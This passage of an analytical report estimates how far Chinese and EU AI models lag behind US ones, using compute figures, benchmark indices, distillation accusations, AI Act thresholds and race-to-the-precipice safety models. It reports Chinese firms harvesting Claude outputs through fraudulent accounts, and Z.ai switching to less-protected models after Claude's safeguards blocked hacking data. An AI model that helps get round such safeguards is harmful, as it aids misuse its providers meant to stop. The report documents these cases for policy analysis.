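| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 2.4 points higher, which is two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The full lag was longer because Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4. OpenAI's o3 had passed Kimi K2 Thinking's score in April, so by the one-point rule Kimi K2 Thinking was 6.7 months behind at release. That is still much less than the roughly three years it would take training compute to grow 120-fold at four to five times a year.

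The 120-fold ratio is very uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio has a lower bound of about two.

Grok 4 is also not representative of American models. It used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. Grok 3 used ten times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same month, and also scored lower. Much of the hundredfold gap therefore reflects how widely American companies differ in the performance they get from their compute. Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth as much compute as GPT-5, the best-scoring model in the table.

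### What a sevenfold difference is worth

Comparing two models that one company released at about the same time is a better way to measure the effect of compute, since they probably share many of their methods. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 two days apart. GPT-5 took 13 times as much compute and scored 10.4 points higher, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a sevenfold difference in compute adds nearly 8 points, equal to 6.6 months of progress at 14 points a year. The estimates of America's lead in chips, from 5:1 to 14:1, correspond to lags of 5.5 to 9 months.

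This is close to the lag that testers find, but the calculation rests on one pair of models. The calculated lag would be under five months if GPT-5's true compute were three times the estimate, and more than 11 months if it were a third of the estimate. Estimates labeled "Speculative" can be off by even more. OpenAI may also have put less effort into a model it gave away.

The general pattern is more certain than the exact numbers. Each tenfold increase in compute brings a limited gain, so having many times more chips produces only a modest lead in capability. On these figures, growth in training compute accounts for only about 6 of the 14 points the frontier gains each year. The rest comes from better methods, which a follower can adopt without owning more chips.

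### Better methods and a known path

Methods have improved a lot since GPT-4. gpt-oss-120b used less than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute and scored 14 points higher. Further training can also raise a model's score with little extra compute. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 2.4 points above the January version, and Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both.

Better methods alone would not keep the lag short, because American companies use them too. Either Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones, or they adopt American methods quickly.

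There is some evidence that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 5.6 points above gpt-oss-120b on almost the same compute. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's view that export controls have pushed Chinese companies toward smaller models that need less compute. Grogan attributes DeepSeek-V3's low cost to its mixture of experts and to training with 8-bit arithmetic. Both techniques are public, however, so they give no lasting advantage. Qwen's 5.6-point lead could also come from distillation or from training aimed at the benchmarks.

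The case for quick copying is stronger. A follower knows that an approach works before trying it, and can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that American laboratories use enormous amounts of compute to advance the frontier and that Chinese developers can learn from the results. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, within four months. Quick copying also fits the fact that Chinese models have stayed behind, since a developer that relies on copying has nothing left to copy once it catches up.

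### Where American compute goes

The final training run uses a small share of a large company's compute. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, GPT-5's estimated training compute equals 1.9 million H100s working for a day. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025, enough to repeat the run in about two days. Kimi K2 Thinking would have needed 10,000 H100s, or half a per cent of the chips in China, for 12 days.

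In 2025, China's smaller total stock of chips did not stop its developers from training a model near the frontier. US developers used most of their extra compute for other things, such as serving users, testing new ideas, and training models they never released. Grogan notes that GPT-5 used less compute in pre-training, the initial training on text, than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because more work on a smaller model gave better results. Grogan concludes that frontier capability no longer requires huge pre-training runs. Even if that is right, OpenAI may have needed a lot of compute to discover it.

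Chinese developers have less computing power to spare for such discoveries. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives at a Beijing conference in January 2026 described American computing infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger and said the shortage makes them concentrate on current projects. Concentrating on proven methods keeps the lag short but makes it harder for them to find the next method first.

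Chinese companies also need compute to serve users. In July 2025 Epoch AI noted that dozens of developers shared China's chips, and that ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve users with Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. Publishing weights probably reduces the compute these companies need, because other companies can then run the models on their own hardware. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese models with open weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

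### Distillation

Google researchers first developed distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) in 2015, for image and speech recognition. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that developers now commonly use it to produce synthetic training data. They put many questions to the stronger model and train their own model on its answers. Companies routinely distill their own models this way. Distillation saves compute because the weaker model gets worked solutions that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

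Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
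| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models', and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

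On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of running distillation campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

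China's commerce ministry rejects such accusations, saying that they lack any evidence and ignore how soon Chinese models come out after American ones, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own changes in the model's design, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

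The ministry's point about timing partly answers one accusation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 for most of June, so it had been on sale for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's outputs in a last stage of training, but hardly for most of it. The point is a much weaker answer to Anthropic's own account, which mainly concerns its older Opus models.

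Evidence also comes from outside the American government and the companies that say they are victims. According to GSMinfo's Ukrainian report *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train models on the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems.

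It seems well established that distillation happens, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much it shortens the lag. Anthropic says its research found a "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but gives no figure. A proper estimate would require training the same model with and without the distilled data and comparing the scores.

Cybersecurity results offer indirect evidence that distillation matters. The Decoder explains Kimi K3's weak exploit scores by saying that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so data collected from Claude would contain few good examples of that work. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy American models' cybersecurity skills, gave up on Fable because of its safeguards, and turned to models it thought were less protected. GLM-5.3 then became the best open-weight model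 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. But Z.ai could also have improved the model by training it on the hacking exercises it had built.

### What the tests leave out

The lag may also look short because common tests don't measure some of the gains from extra compute. According to Exame, GLM-5.2 scored 81 on a test of command-line work, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 85, but on long programming tasks it scored 13, half of Opus 4.8's 26. The lag is also longer on private tests, which is consistent with this explanation.

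This can explain at most a few months of the difference between the predicted and estimated lag. Even Tveit Ihle's estimate from private tests, eight to ten months, is well short of the 15 to 17 months that the simple conversion predicts. Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a country's companies can serve or how many AI agents they can run at once, which depend much more directly on chips than benchmark scores do.

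### Predictions that chip limits will lengthen the lag

Some analysts accept that compute has mattered little so far but expect it to matter more as training runs grow. A company with 100,000 H100s could have completed a training run the size of GPT-5's in 19 days. If frontier runs keep growing four to five times a year, the same chips would need 10 to 16 months to complete a frontier run two years after GPT-5. GPT-5's smaller pre-training run shows that this growth is not guaranteed.

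Earlier predictions of this kind have a mixed record. In July 2025 Epoch AI expected compute to put China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, though it thought Chinese developers could still train frontier models. The chip shortage has continued, as it expected, but the lag did not grow over the following year. At the Beijing conference in January 2026, Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening, but on the ECI the gap narrowed from 8.6 points to 5.2 by September. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. It is too early to judge that forecast.

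Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and many others had expected a Chinese model to get close to the American frontier about six months after Kimi K3's actual release. Whether they were wrong depends on the test. Kimi K3 came within 3 points of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index but was about 5 points behind on the ECI, a gap equal to more than four months of progress. Elon Musk's similar forecast in June, that China would match the frontier of the time by early 2027, is still open.

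Chip shortages have delayed individual companies, but one company's delay lengthens the national lag only until another company releases a better model. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips held up a release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek made progress only after switching to Nvidia chips, allegedly smuggled, for some of the training, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*. The national lag grew in late 2025, when no Chinese model advanced the frontier, but fell again once Moonshot released Kimi K2.5.

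These predictions have not been tested fairly, because Chinese developers kept getting advanced chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* adds to the evidence from published weights that earlier models from the same companies match Nvidia's older Hopper chips. These developers therefore seem to have moved to a newer generation of American chips while export controls were in force. The rental rule of November 2026 could change that.

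The first reports of its effects came within days. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025. A person familiar with the company told Reuters (via The Business Times) that Moonshot expects its major releases to be at least 12 months apart if it loses all its overseas computing power. The same person thought Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chip makers.

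Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. A source blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. The rule is very unlikely to have caused the missed date, because it had only just taken effect and existing suppliers still had time to get a licence. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs like one with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

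A longer interval between releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. The lag grows by a day each day until the next release, so lengthening the interval from six months to 12 adds three months to the average. If the late model were no better than the one planned for the earlier date, the lag on release day would also be six months longer. Both figures assume that no other Chinese company releases a comparable model in the meantime.

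The rough conversion from compute to months gives a smaller effect. In the previous section's example, ending all Chinese renting of American chips raised the ratio between the two countries' compute from 4.3 to 7. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, that change corresponds to about 2 points, or less than two months. The effect on Moonshot would be larger than this national average because the company prefers overseas providers.

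The forecast of a nine-month lag, which Tom's Hardware linked to both chips and distillation, seems to have started as an estimate about distillation alone. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS, The Information reported on 25 November that one source said DeepSeek had internally estimated the current gap at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine if American companies blocked distillation completely. That would mean distillation shortens the lag by three to six months. This is the only such public figure, but it comes from one anonymous source and nobody has published the method behind it.

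Distillation may also be hard to block completely. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's become harder to use. However, employees of Chinese AI companies told The Information that it is becoming almost impossible to extract the full reasoning of the best American models.

A lag of nine months would be close to earlier estimates. The lag on the ECI was eight and a half months at the end of 2025, and CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight. A single reading of nine months in 2027 could therefore reflect a gap between releases or a different set of tests. A lag that stayed that long after several Chinese companies had released their next flagship models would be a better sign that the limits had started to have an effect.

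## Placing the European Union

The EU's position in frontier AI depends almost entirely on one company, Mistral. Semafor's *Europe should build AI* calls it Europe's only AI firm anywhere near the frontier, and Mistral is the only EU company with a model of its own on Epoch AI's September 2026 list. Using Epoch AI's data for 2025, the bank MUFG counts 104 notable language models from the United States, 62 from China, six from Europe and two from Britain.

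Many comparisons leave the EU out. CAISI tests Chinese models against American ones, and Epoch AI's headline figures on chip ownership and imports don't include an EU share. The EU's lag is less stable than China's because several Chinese companies advance their country's frontier, while the EU's frontier advances only when Mistral releases a better model.

### Mistral's lag on the ECI

Mistral Medium 3 came out on 7 May 2025 and scored 134.9 in Epoch AI's December 2025 table. The first American model at that level was OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, which makes the lag 237 days, or about eight months.

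The confidence interval for that score runs from 124.9 to 136.5. At the low end, Medium 3 would only have matched GPT-4, which was almost 26 months old, and at the high end it would have matched o1-mini. The September 2026 version of the index narrows the interval to 132.0 to 136.5. Every score in that range is above that of the best American model before o1-mini and slightly below o1-mini's, so the lag stays at about eight months.

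The next Mistral model on the list to beat Medium 3 was Medium 3.5, released on 28 April 2026, with a score of 142.5. By Epoch AI's one-point rule, it was 13 months behind the United States, counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine months behind China, counting from Qwen3-235B-Thinking. (Counting from OpenAI's o1, which it roughly matched, the American lead was 16 months.)

Mistral launched a preview of a much stronger model, Large 4, on 6 October, too late for the September list, but its score on another index allows a rough estimate of where it would be. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, between DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro (36) and Kimi K3 (44). Those two models score 155.2 and 157.3 on the ECI, which suggests about 156 for Large 4.

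| Date | Best EU model | ECI | Months behind the US | Months behind China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2025 | Medium 3 | 135.3 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 28 April 2026 | Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 12.9 | 9.1 |
| 5 October 2026 | Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 18.2 | 14.4 |
| 6 October 2026 | Large 4 (preview) | about 156 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 December 2026 | Large 4 | about 156 | 9.0 | 4.7 |

(All rows use the September 2026 scores and the one-point rule. The last two rows are estimates.)

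On these figures, the release of Large 4 cut the EU's lag behind the United States by 11 months. The size of the drop is uncertain because the estimate compares Large 4 with only two other models, and Large 4 may do better on one index than on the other. But any ECI score between those of DeepSeek's model and Kimi K3 would put Large 4 seven to eight months behind the American frontier at launch.

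Head Topics' *Mistral AI*, a French analysis reposted from the technology site Frandroid, has a similar result. It combines Frandroid's own tests with an overall score, which is 85.0 points for Large 4. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that score in February 2026, and GPT-5.2 came close in December 2025, so Frandroid puts the lag at 8 to 10.5 months. Kimi K3 passed 85 points in mid-July, nearly three months before Large 4 appeared. Frandroid was checking a claim by the politician Marine Le Pen, who said in a debate on 4 December that Mistral was six to eight months behind the Americans.

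The lag will grow again until Mistral's next big release. Frandroid counts nine new records by closed American models in 2026, against one large model from Mistral. It estimates that Mistral's next large model, Large 5, would need about 100 points to be within six months of the American frontier if it came out in March 2027. Mistral would have to gain 15 points in about five months, after taking 11 months to gain 20 points between Large 3 and Large 4.

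### Large 4 against Chinese open models

Mistral published Large 4's weights at the end of October, after three more weeks of training. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for programming, but its lead over other open-weight models is small. It scored 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 40% for GLM-5.3.

Its overall results are weaker. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the finished model 26 points on version 5 of the index and Medium 3.5 only 5. The best Chinese model had 47 in November and the best American model had 65. The preview of Large 4 was one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the previous version of the index and seven points behind on version 5, though DeepSeek had updated its model in the meantime.

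Large 4's best cybersecurity result is a poor measure of how far it is from the frontier. The preview scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E, a test of reproducing and patching software flaws, which Mistral says is the highest score of any model. But GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% because they declined to do the tasks. On DeepsecBench, another test in the same index, GPT-6 Astra scored 37% and Large 4 scored 16%. A customer who needs a flaw reproduced may still prefer Large 4 to a model that refuses.

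### Chips in the EU and chips owned by EU companies

Estimates of the EU's share of AI computing power are mostly close to 5%. MUFG's chart puts it at under 5%. Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office* summarises a July 2026 report from an expert forum convened by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. According to that report, the EU hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power and produces 15% of global GDP. The estimates are not fully independent, since several draw on Epoch AI's list of known clusters.

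These figures count chips located in the EU, many of which may belong to American cloud companies. There is no good estimate of how many belong to EU companies. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies own just over 5%, so EU companies, other American companies and buyers in the rest of the world together own at most 24%.

Most frontier developers rent their chips, but Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the cluster had about 9,500 H100e, roughly half a per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Mistral's total is larger, because this figure covers only the training cluster.

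IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral plans to have 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

The EU's public supercomputers are also small by the standards of American companies. JUPITER, which opened in Jülich, Germany, in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, or roughly 24,000 H100e. That is more than twice Mistral's training cluster, but many scientific projects share JUPITER. In 2025 the Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all five were built with chips as fast as Nvidia's B200, they would add 1.25 million H100e, less than OpenAI alone was using in December 2025.

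### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031 is a scenario project by technology policy writers and investors about what could happen to Europe if it falls behind in AI. Its *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's current share of AI computing power at about 5% and projects that it will reach 8% in 2028, then fall back to slightly above 5% in 2031.

The forecast starts with the world total. It assumes that growth will slow from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the chip industry will not have enough extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The total would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. The forecasters checked this against the number of EUV machines they expect. Half of those machines' capacity would be enough to make 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI chips over the period.

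For Europe, the forecasters listed existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. Their combined capacity would be about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, with 37% of the 2031 capacity in France. Despite this tenfold growth, Europe's share of capacity would barely change because other countries would be building as fast.

| Region | Share in 2031 if policy does not change |
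|---|---|
| United States | a bit less than 70% |
| China | about 15% |
| Rest of the world | about 11% |
| Europe | slightly above 5% |

The forecast's biggest assumption is that companies and governments will build most of what they have announced. Cancelled projects would lower the European figure, and projects still to be announced would raise it. The forecast also covers countries outside the EU, including Norway, which has 9% of the projected European capacity. Leaving Norway out would lower the 2031 share by about half a percentage point. Measuring in gigawatts instead of H100e makes little difference to the comparison between Europe and the United States, since both use the same chips. But it raises China's current share from about 5% to 11.5%, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

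Even today's 5% is uncertain. An earlier version of the Europe 2031 forecast cites an assumption by the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, that the United States has 87% of the world's AI computing power in 2026 and China has 11%, which would leave 2% for all other countries combined.

In a more hopeful scenario, Europe adopts a much more ambitious policy and its share reaches 15% by 2031, with most of the gain coming from the American share. Europe would then have about 56 gigawatts instead of 21. The forecasters want this partly because foreign governments would be more reluctant to cut off a continent that owned so much computing power. But they expect Europe to reach that share partly by attracting American AI companies, and data centres owned by those companies would protect Europe less.

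### The AI Act's compute threshold

EU law uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule covers any model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if it is capable enough.

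A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, and developers must publish a summary of their training data. But developers report the amount of compute in technical documents for regulators, which they do not have to publish, so outside analysts still have to estimate it.

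In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, Qwen3-Max was over the threshold, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 were each at less than half the threshold. The threshold would have covered GPT-4, a 2023 model that used twice the threshold amount, but not Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 19 points higher on the ECI.

For newer models, the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives the amount of training text needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The scores are from version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index.

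| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 44 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 38 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 93 trillion | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion | 39 |

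DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, so Kimi K3 has very probably crossed the threshold. The two Flash models may well be under it, even though both scored higher than Large 4. The rule covers only the main training run, but the Act also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data.

Large 4 has probably crossed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations too. Training took two months, according to a Romanian report, StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*. If Mistral's 3,800 chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 60 days, they performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At half that speed, the total would be almost exactly at the threshold.

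Mistral's Pierre Stock said that Chinese competitors use two to three times as much computing power as Mistral used for Large 4, according to Qubit's Hungarian article *Megérkezett a Le Chonk, vagyis a Dagi, az EU legjobb AI-modellje* (2026). If Stock is right and Large 4 is at or above the threshold, the leading Chinese models are well over it.

### Whether the EU is out of the contest

Some European leaders no longer think Europe needs its own frontier model. According to an Armenian report, Mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026), Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued in September that Europe need not develop frontier technology to benefit from it. Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal AI company Legora, called the idea of building a competitive frontier laboratory wishful thinking.

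Financial evidence also suggests that European developers are far behind American ones. The AI Office's forum found that European frontier developers together earn about 1% as much as their American counterparts. *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, by the economics columnist Keynes, mentions a proposal to catch up by spending about €800 billion over three years and compares it to a jogger's dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. Mistral, a French developer, raised €3 billion in September. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* includes a chart of Epoch AI's data in which the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

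Large 4 complicates that view. Its developer has a tiny fraction of OpenAI's computing power, yet on release day the model was about as close to the American frontier as Chinese models were on average in 2026. But to stay that close on average over a year, the company would have to release models much more often, and the EU has no second company to fill the gaps between its releases.

The EU also has strengths that capability scores don't measure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, depend on a European supplier. This gives the EU influence over who can make advanced chips, but it does not give EU developers more of them. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) argues that Europe should use its leading firms and research centres to show Washington the value of working together on AI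 and China, as the two did on sanctions against Russia.

Keynes also finds evidence of the AI boom in European economic data, even though the EU makes few leading models. Companies can gain from AI by using it well, whoever built it. In reply to von der Leyen's argument, a Mistral representative said that much of the value stays with those who build the frontier technology, and called giving up on it a strategic mistake.

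Relying on foreign models is also risky. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that an American order can cut off European users. The AI Office's forum defined sovereignty partly as having access to frontier models from any country and a choice of suppliers. By that standard, an open-weight model eight months behind the frontier is a useful fallback, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that a European company runs on its own machines.

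## How the estimates enter race models, forecasts and policy

The gap between rival developers may affect how carefully they work as well as which of them gets ahead. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend months on safety testing, while one with a rival close behind may skip it. Several groups of researchers have built formal models of this idea, in which the chance of a disaster depends on the size of the gap and on who knows that size.

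### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

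Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as the first amount is no larger than the second. The highest safety level the leader can afford is therefore

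*s* = Δ / *e*,

or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

Converting a lead in months into a value of Δ requires knowing how much time a developer would save by dropping all its precautions. Nobody has measured this for AI. If dropping them saved 12 months, a six-month lead would mean Δ = 0.5, and the chance of a disaster would be as follows.

| Leader's lead | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
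| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

The same example shows the effect of a wrong estimate. If the enmity is 1 and the leader believes it is six months ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the true lead is three months and the follower knows it, the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.25. The leader's mistake changes who wins, but the chance of a disaster is about 75%, the same as if the leader had known its true lead. If the leader instead believes it is three months ahead when the true lead is six, it unnecessarily cuts its safety level to 0.25, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

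Even accurate knowledge of the gap can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, where a higher µ means that capability matters more compared with cutting corners. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

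| Enmity | µ | Know nothing | Know their own | Know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know neither side's capability, each has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety would barely improve it. When they know both capabilities, they cut corners whenever the two are close, however strong both teams are. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. In the first two rows, two weak teams meet less often than two closely matched ones, so it is safer for teams to know only their own capability than to know both. In the third row, low capabilities are common, so knowing both is safer.

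More competitors usually increase the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 1 and µ of 2, two teams that know nothing choose complete safety, but five such teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

In this model, only the leader's margin over the second-best team matters, wherever that team is. In September 2026, the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were less than a point apart on the ECI, while the best Chinese model was about 5 points behind. If companies are the teams, the pressure to cut corners comes mostly from American rivals. China's lag behind the US matters only if each country acts as a single team.

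### When a smaller gap is safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger known lead never makes the race more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe get a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

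A follower with almost no chance of winning waits, which is safe. A follower with a real chance may gamble if it badly wants to avoid losing. In one example, a state that deploys the best version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% for a version one step below its knowledge. A follower that catches up can therefore match its earlier performance at a much lower risk. Closing the gap makes the race safer when enmity is high and the follower is capable, but more dangerous when enmity is low or the follower is weak.

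Stafford and his co-authors warn against treating this as a reason to help one side. In their model, reducing enmity never raises the risk, but changing the gap can raise or lower it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the follower would give up one kind of technology and the leader would share other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither very small nor very large.

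Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the original model. A team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the better team wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the better team always wins, which is the extreme case.

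When luck matters a lot, a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities as well as their own are less safe than teams that know only their own if *m* is above 6, and safer if *m* is below 6. So whether published estimates of the gap are harmful depends partly on how predictable AI research is. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's are still at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

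Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of a wrong estimate with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The space race shows that accurate information can also start a race, since the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a real and narrow lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

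All of these models assume that the competitors want the same prize, which may not be true of the United States and China. In testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan put leading Chinese models several months or more behind American ones, but said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, education and government rather than aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He added that China's military and security agencies also want better AI, so the two countries still compete in some of the areas where they are most hostile to each other.

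### What AI 2027 assumed about China

Scenario writers need numbers for the lag and for each country's computing power. The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research until it creates superintelligence. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in 2026, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

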